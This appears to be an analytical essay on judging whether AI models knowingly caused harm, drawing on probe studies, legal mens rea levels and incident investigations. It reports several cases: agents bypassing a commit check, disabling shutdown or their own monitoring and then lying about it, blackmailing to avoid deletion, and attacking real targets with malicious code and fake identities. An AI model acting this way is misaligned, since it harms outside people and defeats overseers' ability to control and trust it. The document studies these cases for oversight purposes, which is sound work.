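"Impossibility" is a strong word for this result. Friedl and colleagues prove that such training can't guarantee honesty, but they don't show that it will produce a dishonest model or estimate how often it would. A real training method may also favour some solutions over others that score equally well, and if it favours honest ones, the theorem doesn't apply. Developers could also use feedback that depends on more than behaviour, for example by reading the model's internals, which Friedl and colleagues recommend studying. For the backup case, the result means that if an agent says it didn't know, that is weak evidence, even if its answers were perfect throughout training.

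### Why it is hard to label what a model believes

A lie detector that reads a model's internals still has to be tested, and for that researchers need examples in which they already know what the model believed. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that such examples are scarce. On their interpretationist view, a model could have a belief without any easily readable representation of it, so their standard for belief differs from the one in the company's precise definition.

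One obstacle is role play. In a scenario from MASK, a test of honesty, the model is assigned the role of a secret service agent who must answer the President's questions about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied any breach, but it wrote the reply like a scene from a novel, describing its own posture and gaze. Smith and colleagues doubt that it believed it was deceiving anyone. An agent in a staged disk-cleaning session might similarly treat the user and the backup as fictional, and its choice would then be weak evidence of how it treats real people's files.

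Prompts can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a rival model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have this effect, and models playing MASK characters almost always dropped the role when told they could stop. Smith and colleagues conclude that Gemini had probably come to believe it was Qwen, so its false statements about its identity weren't lies. Researchers who assumed that a belief carries over from one prompt to another would have labelled those statements lies.

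A model's goals are uncertain too. Biologists can usually assume that an animal wants to eat, escape, fight or mate, and infer its beliefs from its actions. Nobody has a comparable list for language models, so an investigator often has to guess both the model's beliefs and its goals.

The difference between speaking and acting is also small in a language model. The best evidence that someone is lying is often an action that conflicts with what they say. A chatbot only produces text, so if it says in one conversation that a backup exists and in another that it doesn't, neither statement is better evidence of what it believes. An agent also takes actions, which can be compared with its statements. If the disk agent told the user that nothing was lost and then searched for file-recovery software, the search would be strong evidence that it didn't believe what it said. Smith and colleagues think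 that agents may provide clearer cases, but warn that behaviour outside controlled tests usually has more possible explanations.

Researchers can try to train a known belief into a model, but checking whether the training worked requires the same kind of evidence as checking whether a model holds any other belief.

### Beliefs that change within a text

All these methods are harder to apply because a model may hold a belief at one point in a text and not at another. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how stable a state must be over time to count as a belief.

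Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained probes on Google's Gemma 3 27B to separate factual answers from non-factual ones. To prevent the probes from just detecting which answer the model was supposed to give, they included examples in which a user had asked for the opposite of the truth. They then replayed conversations and compared the probes' scores for true and false answers. In a conversation where the model began to describe itself as a god, the probes went from scoring true answers higher to scoring false answers higher on questions about that topic. The gap between true and false answers to basic science questions stayed roughly the same.

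When the model played both sides of an argument about whether it was conscious, the probe's readings swung with the side it was playing. A story about a conscious model affected them much less. Lampinen and colleagues, who include Shanahan, think the representations follow the role the model is playing, and that its underlying knowledge may not have changed. They tested few conversations and haven't found the mechanism. Still, a probe that works at the start of a session can give the wrong answer later.

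Smolin and Wilder found a similar instability in behaviour. They had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about each case several times, and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in a model's answers to a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Two copies of a model given the same evidence can therefore reach different beliefs because of the words they happened to generate.

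The disk agent may have taken sixty steps between reading the settings file and deleting the folder. A probe might show that the agent represented the backup as the only one at step 3 but not at step 60, or a rerun from step 3 might produce reasoning that mentions the backup when the original reasoning didn't. The short definition most naturally applies to the moment of the command, so an agent that had lost track of the setting by then made a mistake. But the reading at step 60 matters most, and a probe trained on short sessions is least reliable late in a long one.

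## Does a model know what it stores but does not use?

A cook who knows that a friend is allergic to peanuts may still serve that friend a peanut sauce. Usually the allergy was in the cook's memory but didn't come to mind in the kitchen, and few people would say that the cook knowingly harmed the friend. They would judge the cook more harshly if the cook had been thinking about the allergy while stirring in the peanut butter, and more harshly still if the cook had added chilli to hide the taste.

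In a language model, information is *stored* if it is in the weights and the right prompt would bring it out. It is *active* if it is present in the activations or the chain of thought while the model acts. It is *used* if changing it would change what the model does. A cook who is thinking about the allergy will almost always act on it, but a model's activations can carry information that has no effect on the output.

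The precise definition requires only that a probe could find the information, and Shah and colleagues interpret "know" in the same way when they define a mistake. Most readers of the short definition would expect the information to be at least active. Under a literal reading, a harm is not a mistake if a probe could have read the danger from the activations, even if that information did not affect the output.

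### A model that misses medical hazards

A March 2026 test on medical cases gives some idea of how many harms this could affect. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 400 patient cases to Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model from Alibaba. A doctor wrote half of the cases, and the rest were real messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes. Doctors judged 144 of the cases to be hazardous, for example because of an overdose or a dangerous drug interaction.

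The researchers asked the model to say whether each message contained a hazard and what to do about it, then searched its answers for phrases such as "call 911" and "call your doctor". By this measure, the model caught 65 of the 144 hazards (45.1%) and raised a false alarm in 40 of the 256 harmless cases. The researchers also trained probes to tell hazardous cases from harmless ones, and the best had an AUROC of 98.2% on held-out cases.

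AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the probability that a randomly chosen hazardous case gets a higher score from the probe than a randomly chosen harmless one:

*AUROC = P(s_hazard > s_harmless)*

Basu and colleagues report a gap of 53 percentage points between what the model knows and what it does, but they get this by subtracting a hit rate from an AUROC, and the two measure different things. An AUROC measures how well the probe ranks hazards above harmless cases. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%. A hit rate is the share of hazards the probe catches, which depends on how high a score must be to count as an alarm. If every hazard scored 0.3 and every harmless case scored 0.1, the AUROC would be 100%, but a probe that raised the alarm only above 0.5 would catch nothing.

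The paper doesn't give the probe's hit rate, but it reports that the probe classified 96.25% of the 400 cases correctly, presumably with the usual threshold of 0.5. That leaves 15 errors, each either a missed hazard or a false alarm, so the probe caught between 129 (89.6%) and all 144 of the hazards. In the worst case, all 15 errors were hazards that the model's answers also missed. Even then, 64 of the 79 hazards that the answers missed would be detectable from the activations.

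The keyword search also overlooked some good answers because the model often wrote something like "contact the patient's healthcare provider", which wasn't on the list. With a better search, the answers' hit rate rose to 72.9%. The table shows how many missed hazards would move from mistake to misalignment if the precise definition counted everything the probe detected.

| How the researchers scored the answers | Hazards the answers missed | Missed hazards the probe detected | Number that would move, per hundred missed |
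|---|---|---|---|
| Original keyword search | 79 | 64 to 79 | 81 to 100 |
| Improved keyword search | 39 | 24 to 39 | 62 to 100 |

Most of the misses would therefore count as misalignment under either method. However, the probe may not have detected the model's assessment of the danger. A probe at the earliest layer, where the model had done little processing, had an AUROC of 96.4%, so it may have relied largely on the words in the messages. Hazards also made up 66% of the doctor-written cases but only 6% of the real messages. A classifier that labeled every doctor-written case hazardous and every real message harmless would be right 80% of the time without using any medical knowledge.

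### Is the information used?

Basu and colleagues also tried to make the model act on the information. They calculated the average difference in activations between the hazards it had caught and those it had missed, then added this difference to its activations while it processed a case. At the highest strength, this corrected 19 of the 79 misses but made the model miss 4 of the 65 hazards it had caught before. At a tenth of that strength, it corrected five misses and caused five new ones, which was no better than a random change.

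Another experiment used a second network, trained to break the activations into simpler patterns. Of these patterns, 3,695 were associated with hazards, but strengthening the 20 most relevant changed none of the answers. This suggests that these patterns had little influence on their own, but the model may have relied on information elsewhere in its activations. A more direct test would remove the hazard information and check whether the model then missed the 65 hazards it had caught.

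A fairer comparison gives the probe and the model the same task. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (Lu, Wang and Huang, 2026) did this with grammar. In "John told Mary to leave", Mary is the one who should leave, but in "John promised Mary to leave", it is John. The best probe on Qwen3-14B Instruct identified the right person in all 48 test sentences, while the model answered correctly 79.2% of the time. Most of the model's errors came in sentences like the second, where the nearest name is the wrong answer. The researchers picked the best of many probes on a small set of sentences, which inflates the probe's score. Still, a gap this large on the same two-way choice is good evidence that a model can fail to use active information.

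Research on tool use suggests one way a model could store information without using it. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) trained one probe to detect whether a model needed a tool and another to detect whether it would call one. In the late layers, just before the model produced its next word, the two probes' directions were almost at right angles. The activations could therefore contain the information that a tool was needed without making the model much more likely to call one.

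### Beliefs and actions in a grid world

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) measured how well a model's moves fitted its apparent beliefs. The model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal on a small grid. It saw the whole map as text before each of its 3,194 moves.

The researchers used probes to estimate the model's belief *q*, a set of probabilities for where it was, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. They also inferred from its moves how much it seemed to value each possible situation, *g*. If the model made move *a*, the belief-action gap was

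*R = max_a′ E_q[g(result of a′)] − E_q[g(result of a)]*

Here *E_q* is the average over the situations the model might be in, weighted by *q*, and *a′* ranges over the four possible moves. *R* is zero if the model made the best move given what it appeared to believe and want.

When the model had to move without reasoning, the gap averaged 0.467. After reasoning, it fell to 0.268, although the probes could then identify the model's exact position in only 13.1% of held-out cases, down from 34.8%. Reasoning may therefore have helped the model use its information about the grid rather than improved that information. But the estimates of the model's values predicted only 29.2% of unseen moves before reasoning and 45.2% after it, compared with 25% for random guessing among four moves. Some of the gap, especially before reasoning, may come from errors in those estimates.

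In three cases, the model walked into a wall but, when asked in a separate query, correctly said that the way was blocked. These answers show that it could work this out from the map, but they don't show that the information was active when it moved.

Okcu and colleagues also added a sentence to the model's reasoning saying that its second-choice move was correct. The model switched to that move every time when it had given its first choice a probability below 70%, and in 62.5% of cases when that probability was at least 95%. When they instead added a direction associated with a particular move to the model's activations, it made that move in only 3.6% of cases, the same rate as with a random direction. The written reasoning clearly influenced the moves. The researchers acknowledge that the failed edits don't rule out that the model used the information in its activations, because they tested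 only a few ways of changing it.

### Models that don't act on their own weaknesses

A model might also fail to use what it knows about itself. In *MIRROR*, Wang (2026) tested 16 models on tasks where they could answer alone, decline, or get help from a tool or a person. A model's weak subjects were those where its accuracy was below its median across eight subjects. In their weak subjects, the models answered alone and were wrong in 56.2% of cases according to Wang's discussion, but the main results give 60.0% for the same baseline.

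Neither figure measures how often the models ignored something they knew. Wang identified the weak subjects from test scores, not from evidence that the models were aware of their weaknesses. A model that never asked for help and answered 40% of the questions correctly would fail on the other 60%, whether or not it knew its limits.

The comparison between conditions is more informative about cause. When Wang gave the models their own scores, the failure rate stayed about the same, at 60.5%. Adding instructions on how to act on the scores reduced it to 51.4%. When an outside program used the scores to decide which tasks the models could do alone, the rate fell to 14.3%. Part of that drop is automatic, because a task the model hands over cannot count as its failure. Supplying self-knowledge had little effect without instructions, but the experiment can't show what happens to self-knowledge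 that a model already has, because Wang had no access to the models' internals.

Newer models also state relevant facts and then act badly. In *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026), four models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4, managed an importer's stock for 26 simulated weeks and explained every order. The models identified 84–88% of hidden problems, such as a congested port, usually within a week. In scenarios with long-lasting problems, 34–43% of the weeks they diagnosed correctly still ended with the product out of stock. The diagnosis was active, since the model wrote it down as it placed the order. But some weeks may have been too severe to rescue, and a model can know that a port is congested without knowing that a particular order will be too small. Most of these failures look like mistakes under the short definition.

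### OpenAI's capability test

An older test does not use the word "know". OpenAI's *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper on its programming model Codex, calls a model misaligned with its user's intent if it produces one output when the user would prefer another, and is capable both of producing the preferred output and of telling when the user wants it.

A model counts as capable if a better prompt, a little extra training or a change to its internals would bring out an ability it already has. If it lacks either capability, the obvious alternative is incompetence at the task. But the paper presents the conditions only as sufficient for misalignment, so failing one does not prove that the model is aligned. According to a footnote in the paper, the definition also has "various problems and subtleties".

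The researchers applied the test by showing Codex three worked examples before each programming problem. Codex wrote worse code when the examples contained subtle bugs than when they were correct, and the gap was wider for larger models. Telling it to write correct code helped only a little. The researchers concluded that Codex was misaligned, because it could write better code and because, they assumed, a little extra training would teach it to recognise the instruction. They thought it unlikely that the buggy examples had simply confused Codex, since its training data contained plenty of poor code.

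The table compares the test with Google DeepMind's two definitions.

| Case | Short definition | Precise definition | Codex test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A triage model misses an overdose that a probe can detect | Mistake, unless the model was aware of the danger | Misalignment | Misaligned, if a better prompt or light training would make it report the overdose |
| A model can describe a drug interaction when asked, but the information isn't active when it recommends the drugs | Mistake | Unclear | Misaligned |
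| A model repeats a misprinted dose and has never seen the right one | Mistake | Misalignment, taken literally | Incompetent |
| A simple loan model marks down minority applicants | Mistake | Misalignment | Incompetent, because it can't tell what the lender wants |

The second case is unclear under the precise definition. A probe would find nothing in the activations, but Shah and colleagues also say a system knows all the information it contains. The Codex test clearly includes stored information. It also handles the misprinted dose better than the precise definition, since no prompt could bring out a number the model never learned. But by this test the forgetful cook would be misaligned, because a reminder would have prevented the harm.

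### Mistake or misalignment?

The best reason to call unused knowledge a mistake is that it doesn't make the AI an adversary, so ordinary testing should reveal the problem. Basu and colleagues found the missed hazards by running 400 cases and reading the answers, and needed the probe only to investigate them. A model trying to let patients come to harm would have to use its information about the hazard, for instance to decide when to give false reassurance.

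The case for calling this misalignment is that the model already holds the information and developers could draw it out. Basu and colleagues suggest running a probe alongside the model to flag cases for human review. Training may also work. In *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning*, Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues (2026) gave four models science questions that contained errors. The models pointed out the error in 10–35% of cases when told to answer, and said there was a problem in 75–95% when asked whether there was one. Every test question was flawed, so a tendency to say yes would also raise the second figure. The researchers then trained a Qwen model on its own judgements and answers, without a stronger model to teach it. This substantially reduced its failures to object by teaching it to use an ability it already had.

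But these remedies don't require anyone to treat the model as an adversary. A probe that flags dangerous answers works much like the shields that Shah and colleagues recommend for mistakes, and training a model to use what it knows makes it more capable. Information that had no influence on a harmful action is therefore better evidence of a mistake than of misalignment, even though the precise definition favors classifying the action as misalignment. It is hard to prove that the information had no influence, however, because a failed attempt to steer the model is only weak evidence of that.

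## How can investigators tell whether a model knew?

A company that catches its model deleting monitoring code needs to know whether the model was confused, because a cheap filter that stops a confused model won't stop one that is deliberately trying to escape oversight. If the company guesses wrong, it either pays for defences it doesn't need or leaves a misaligned model free to try again.

Investigators also have to convince other people. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* predicts resistance to an expensive response, partly because of past sensationalism and because many alarming AI behaviours have turned out to have harmless explanations. A strong case could still justify measures short of withdrawing the model, such as closer monitoring or more staff and computing power for the safety team.

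### The steps of an investigation

Model forensics works best when investigators can recreate the incident. They need at least the full record of the agent's messages and a copy of the files it was working with. If the agent also used live websites, another language model may have to imitate their responses, which makes the replay less exact.

The investigators begin by reading the chain of thought, which *Model Incrimination* treats as a rich source of possible explanations but not as proof. For each explanation, they work out what else should happen if it is true. They then change a detail of the prompt or the files, run the model many times, and compare how often it takes the action. They can also restart a run from different points to find out when the action became likely.

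The funding-email experiment described earlier shows why reading a model's stated reasons isn't enough. When Aditya and Gerson replaced the surveillance material with mundane content, the share of runs in which Kimi K2.5 disclosed concerns to investors fell from 65% to zero. Removing only the ethically troubling content lowered it to 35%, a drop roughly three times as large as that from any other single change. But of the many reasons the model gave for its disclosures, ethics was not the one it cited most often, so someone who relied on those reasons would have underestimated the most important cause.

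Ethics was also only part of the explanation. The model disclosed the concerns in 88% of runs when the email was going to the company's board, 23% when it was going to a regulator and 11% when it was going to landlords. If concern about the surveillance were the only cause, the model would presumably have told the regulator more often. Aditya and Gerson conclude that the recipient's financial stake also mattered. They reduced the rate to about 3% only by removing several factors at once, and some factors had no visible effect until they had removed the stronger ones. An investigator who changes one factor at a time can therefore wrongly rule out a real cause.

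Investigators have no known correct answer to check their explanation of a model's action against, so *Model Incrimination* relies on agreement between independent experiments, meaning ones that a single flaw would not invalidate together. Two experiments that both depend on the model's written reasoning are not independent, because both would fail if that reasoning was misleading.

### Kimi K2 Thinking and the blocked commit

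The coding task described earlier is the most instructive example. In 13% of runs, Kimi K2 Thinking got around an automatic check instead of fixing the errors that blocked its commit, the step that saves work to a project's history.

The researchers first tested whether the shortcut was deliberate. If the model was avoiding work, it should take the shortcut less often when there was less work to avoid, and the rate did fall smoothly as they reduced the number of errors. If the model had instead misunderstood the task and thought it should leave the errors alone, it should sometimes have recommended leaving them when the researchers described the situation in the third person, but it never did. Together with the model's remarks in its reasoning about how much work the fixes would be, these results make a good case that it knew it was taking a shortcut.

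To test separately whether Kimi K2 Thinking knew that the user would object, the researchers let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would check. A narrow review would miss the workaround and a broad one would catch it. A model that expected disapproval might choose the narrow review more often after cheating than after doing the job properly. Kimi K2 Thinking did not choose it more often after cheating.

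How much this result should change anyone's mind depends on how likely the test was to expose a model that did know. Call that chance *c*, and suppose for simplicity that a model that didn't know would never fail the test. When a model passes,

*odds that it knew, after the test = odds before the test × (1 − c)*

If an investigator starts with a 50% probability that the model knew, a pass lowers it to about 5% when *c* is 95%. When *c* is 20%, a pass lowers it only to about 44%, so the investigator learns almost nothing from the test.

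*If we had a misalignment warning shot* suggests that *c* may have been low because the model suspected it was being tested, found the choice of reviews confusing, or was unwilling to cover up what it had done. The last possibility is especially important because if an agent knows its user would object, takes the shortcut anyway and leaves it in plain view, it would pass this test but still be misaligned under Google DeepMind's rule.

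The best way to estimate *c* would be to run the test on a model that researchers know to be guilty. The post describes a rough attempt using a payment task. One copy of a model was instructed to send money to an address one letter different from a friend's. To create an innocent copy, the researchers edited the record of an honest payment so that the wrong letter appeared everywhere. Both records show money going to the wrong address, but only the first copy sent it there on purpose. A useful method of investigation should find only that copy guilty.

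### When the explanation was harmless

The post lists ten alarming behaviours for which researchers later proposed benign explanations. In one, models solving maths problems disabled the mechanism that would have shut them down, even when instructed not to. Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that the models were confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority, although their behaviour had looked like self-preservation. When the researchers made clear that the shutdown instruction came first, the models stopped resisting.

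Another case concerned models that blackmailed people who were about to delete them. Hopman and colleagues removed a sentence from the prompt that told the model to analyse its situation and what this implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals, and Claude Opus 4.1's blackmail rate fell from 86% to 18%. In a separate study, Macar and colleagues found that sentences about self-preservation in the model's reasoning had a negligible effect on how often it resorted to blackmail.

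These two explanations imply different things about what the models knew. The shutdown models apparently didn't know which instruction their developers wanted them to follow, and they complied once they knew, which fits the definition of a mistake. The blackmail experiment identifies a cause of the behaviour but doesn't suggest that the model was unaware that blackmail was harmful or unwelcome. A person who commits blackmail only after someone urges him to think about his prospects still knows what he is doing. Even without the sentence, the model blackmailed someone in nearly a fifth of runs.

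The same problem affects another item on the list. Anthropic investigated cases in which Claude Mythos Preview used overly aggressive methods the user would not have endorsed, and attributed them to an overzealous drive to complete the task. That explanation makes a long-term plot against the developer less likely, but an overzealous model may still know that it is going too far. In this literature, "benign" often means that a model had no hidden hostile goal, which is a lower standard than not knowing that its behavior was unwanted.

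### Anthropic's four incidents

In 2026, investigators had to apply these methods to attacks on real organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained access to such organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models' task was to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the environment and left the connection open.

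In July, Anthropic said that Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. The company withdrew this explanation in September, writing that it should have avoided such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". For the new assessment, it examined three of the incidents in depth. Its researchers read the chain of thought, interrupted copies of the runs to ask questions, replayed the runs with altered evidence, and looked for signs of belief in the models' activations.

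| Model | What it wrote in its reasoning | What changed its behaviour in replays | Anthropic's view of what it knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | The internet it had reached was part of a simulation | Strong hints that its targets were real had little effect, but an unambiguous statement mostly stopped it | Its stated belief was unjustified and perhaps not genuine |
| An internal research model | The internet was a replica, until it recognised a real company and stopped | It stopped in only 5.5% of replays from that point, but in all of them when researchers added to its reasoning that the target was real | It misread evidence in favour of continuing, with weak signs that it did so knowingly |
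| Claude Opus 4.7 | The target was a real company that the exercise allowed it to attack | Clues that nobody had authorised the attack made it significantly less likely to proceed | It accepted that the target was real but did not check whether it had permission |

Opus 4.7 had only half the knowledge the short definition requires. It knew that its target was real, but apparently thought the attack was allowed, because the company had the same name as the fictional target and was reachable from the exercise network. Its response to clues about authorisation supports this reading. So the attack was probably a mistake under the short definition, though a reckless one. Anthropic still calls the recklessness misalignment, which fits the precise definition because a willingness to attack without checking is a feature of the model that its designers would not endorse.

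### What Mythos 5 knew

Claude Mythos 5 is a harder case. It published a malicious software package on a public site, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic showed each tool result from the incident to separate copies of the model, one at a time and without the rest of the run. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, while the original had clearly labelled only 1% that way during the incident. Mythos 5 could therefore recognise the evidence but usually didn't during its task.

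Its answers also changed over the run. When Anthropic paused copies shortly after the model committed to the plan, up to about 88% of the answers acknowledged that its actions could affect the real world. By the time it published the package, more than a thousand actions later, almost none did. Anthropic takes the early answers to suggest that the model knowingly took actions that might be harmful. On this evidence, the model came closer to knowing when it chose the plan than when it carried it out. An investigator might therefore call the harm a mistake if they looked only at the moment of publication, but might not if they looked at the decision.

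A model's answers to follow-up questions are imperfect evidence of what it knew. Mythos 5 admitted the possibility of harm in 13% of ordinary answers, but in 27% when promised that its operators would not see the reply. When it admitted some risk and the researchers asked why it was carrying on, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back its actions in 7%. Anthropic reasons that two contradictory answers can't both honestly report what the model believed. But Smolin and Wilder found that a model's estimates can shift with the reasoning it has just written, so a model could contradict itself because the question changed its belief.

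The replays avoid some of these problems because they measure actions as well as statements. Just before committing to its plan, the model wrote that the target might be real in about 11% of replays without added evidence of a real system and 88% of replays with it. It still went ahead about 45% of the time either way. Only an explicit statement that the machine was live on the public internet stopped it from taking its original route, and even then it searched for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays. The model seems to have changed course when it was certain the target was real, but not when it saw only a substantial chance of harm. Google DeepMind's short definition does not specify how sure a system must be to count as knowing.

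Momentum may partly explain this. When researchers reminded the model which systems were in scope, it stopped immediately in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if it had taken three more turns since. An instruction can therefore remain in a model's context but have much less influence a few turns later.

Anthropic also used a tool that translates activations into ordinary language. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model's text called the environment simulated, the tool's output suggested that the environment was real. The tool's output can include made-up details, and Anthropic considers this evidence weak on its own. The company found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being misleading in its reasoning.

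### The UK AI Security Institute's July tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, encountered similar behaviour from Mythos 5 in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity challenge that it ran 122 times across seven models, this time with internet access deliberately switched on. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused to approve it. AISI found no resulting harm.

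In August, AISI could not say when the agent had understood that its actions were real. Errors in the prompt had led agents in some runs to conclude that the challenge had no solution within its intended scope, which might suggest they were confused. But agents also acted this way in some runs where they had the instructions they needed, so the errors can't explain all of the behavior.

Mythos 5 had referred to the people it was targeting as "personas". The institute's October follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), tested whether thinking of them this way explained the attack. On long tasks, software periodically replaces an agent's history with a summary. The researchers removed misleading words such as "persona" from the summary and added up to 16 details stating or implying that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to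 the test. They then restarted the task in a simulation without access to the real internet, and separately asked the model about its situation.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that continuing would be out of scope and would harm a real person. But the additions did not lower its attack rate. With all 16 in place, it continued the attack in all 25 replays. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25.

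This comes closer than anything in the Kimi case to showing that a model had both kinds of knowledge the short definition requires. The model could state that the action would cause harm and was outside its task. But it did so only when asked, and the question may have led it to consider something it was not considering as it worked. Across the models that continued attacking, Järviniemi and colleagues found explicit reasoning about harm in only 11–57% of the runs. The results also depended on how the question was worded. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said that attacking would harm real people, but only three clearly did so where they said that the maintainer was real.

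The sharp drop after the ban suggests that the model gave more weight to a direct order than to a stranger's interests. It is less clear why 16 statements about the maintainer had no effect when one explicit line mostly stopped Mythos 5 in Anthropic's replays. The two teams used different incidents and restarted them at different stages. Anthropic also put its line in the latest tool result, while AISI's details were in a summary of earlier work, so the momentum that Anthropic observed may explain some of the difference.

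Järviniemi and colleagues also identified 15 kinds of invalid reason that Mythos 5 gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For instance, it found a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project and inferred that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such files. Every invalid reason favoured continuing the attack. Mythos 5 also used them more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability does not explain them. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to finish the task.

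Motivated reasoning explains how a model might have reached a false belief, but doesn't establish whether the model really held it. It also makes the model's written reasoning, where investigations usually start, less reliable as evidence. One of Anthropic's new monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the earlier Mythos 5 incident because it concluded from the reasoning that the environment was simulated. Anthropic's July statement shows that a human investigator reading the same text could make the same error.

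Models' reasons for stopping provide another kind of evidence. In a larger test, AISI put eight models through 100 simulated scenarios in which they could attack someone outside the exercise. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, compared with 32% for GPT-6 Astra and 1% for Claude Opus 5. When Mythos 5 did not go through with an attack, it mainly reasoned about practical obstacles, whereas Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra mainly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. This suggests that awareness of harm usually did little to restrain Mythos 5, although some of the other models may have behaved better partly because they suspected a test.

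*Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic regarded the model's behaviour in the UK incident as severe, and describes it as involving overreach and dishonesty. The dishonesty is easy to establish, since creating a fake identity implies an intent to mislead someone. But that intent does not show that the model knew it was harming anyone, because an agent that took the maintainer for a character in an exercise could also intend to deceive them.

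### OpenAI's monitoring cases

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* that one agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

If the agents sincerely misread their instructions, they didn't know the company would object, and the harm was a mistake. The false denial is evidence against a sincere misreading, because an agent that thinks it had permission has less reason to deny what it did. But a model can also give a false account because it has lost track of its earlier actions. Replays could help, as they did in the shutdown case. If the agents stopped weakening the monitoring once the instructions plainly ruled it out,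 misreading would be the better explanation. If they carried on, it would be hard to believe they had ever relied on permission.

### METR's use of "knowingly"

Few incidents receive this much investigation. In June 2026, the independent evaluator METR's public catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, listed 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. METR scores each case for deception and for overreach, which it defines as "how far beyond its intended scope the agent knowingly went".

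The scoring does little to show what an agent knew. METR assigns each incident to one of four levels according to how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. Claude Opus 4.7 then ranks the overreach within each level by how hard it would have been for a human to do the same thing. These criteria measure how serious an incident was, so an agent that broke through a difficult barrier could score highly whether or not it knew the barrier was there to keep it out.

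The evidence for "knowingly" must therefore come from the incidents themselves, and its quality varies. METR observed 18 of them in its own evaluations, so it has the transcripts. Another 24 are from public documents, mostly Anthropic's reports on its models, and METR warns that these documents often give very limited information. Companies shared the remaining two anonymously.

Deception is some evidence that an agent knew it was overreaching, because an agent that hides what it did probably expects someone to object. The researchers looked for that expectation in Kimi K2 Thinking and did not find it. In 25 incidents the agent both overreached and deceived, and in five it took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. When an agent overreached openly, the judgment that it did so knowingly depends on someone's reading of a transcript or a company's short description. Anthropic's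 first reading of its own incidents was too favourable to Claude, and a reading could just as easily be too harsh. The catalogue would be more informative if it also recorded any tests of what the agent knew, such as replaying the incident with clearer instructions.

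## How would criminal law grade what the model knew?

METR and Google DeepMind both rely on the word "knowingly", which criminal lawyers have defined in detail. The American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1962), which many US states drew on when they rewrote their criminal laws, sets out four levels of *mens rea*, the state of mind that a crime requires. For a harmful result, section 2.02 defines them roughly as follows.

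| Level | The person's state of mind |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Causing the harm is the person's conscious object |
| Knowledge | The person is aware that the harm is practically certain |
| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of the harm |
| Negligence | The person should be aware of such a risk, but isn't |

Recklessness and negligence also require a gross deviation from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would have behaved.

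The word "knowingly" places Google DeepMind's short definition at the second level. If an agent is practically certain that it will cause a harm its developer doesn't want, the harm is misalignment, and if it is less certain, the harm is a mistake. The Code's default threshold is lower, because recklessness is enough for guilt when a statute doesn't specify a state of mind. A person who consciously takes an unjustifiable risk can therefore be guilty, just as a person who is sure of the outcome can.

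The short definition also lacks the Code's rule that purpose can substitute for knowledge. Suppose an agent wants to destroy its company's customer records and tries a method it gives a 2% chance of working. Even if the method works, the agent didn't know it would cause the harm, so on a strict reading its sabotage was a mistake. Shah and colleagues can hardly intend this result. Their precise definition avoids it, because the wish to destroy the records is a cause inside the system that no designer would endorse.

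Under the Code, a mistake is a defence to a charge only if it rules out the state of mind that the charge requires. A hunter who shoots a hiker he took for a deer did not knowingly kill a person. But if he was aware when he fired that the shape might be a person, his mistake is no defence to a charge that requires only recklessness. Google DeepMind's rule would put an AI system's equivalent of this reckless shot in the same category as an unforeseeable accident.

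### A database migration at four levels of belief

Suppose a company asks an agent to move its customer database to a new format. The agent knows the company wants to keep its records and could spend an hour making a backup first, but it starts immediately and destroys them. The table shows how the classification changes with the agent's belief about the risk, assuming the legal verdict is the one a human engineer would receive for the same conduct.

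| Chance of destroying the records, as the agent saw it | Criminal law | Short definition | Precise definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Knowledge | Misalignment | Misalignment, because the designers would not endorse going ahead |
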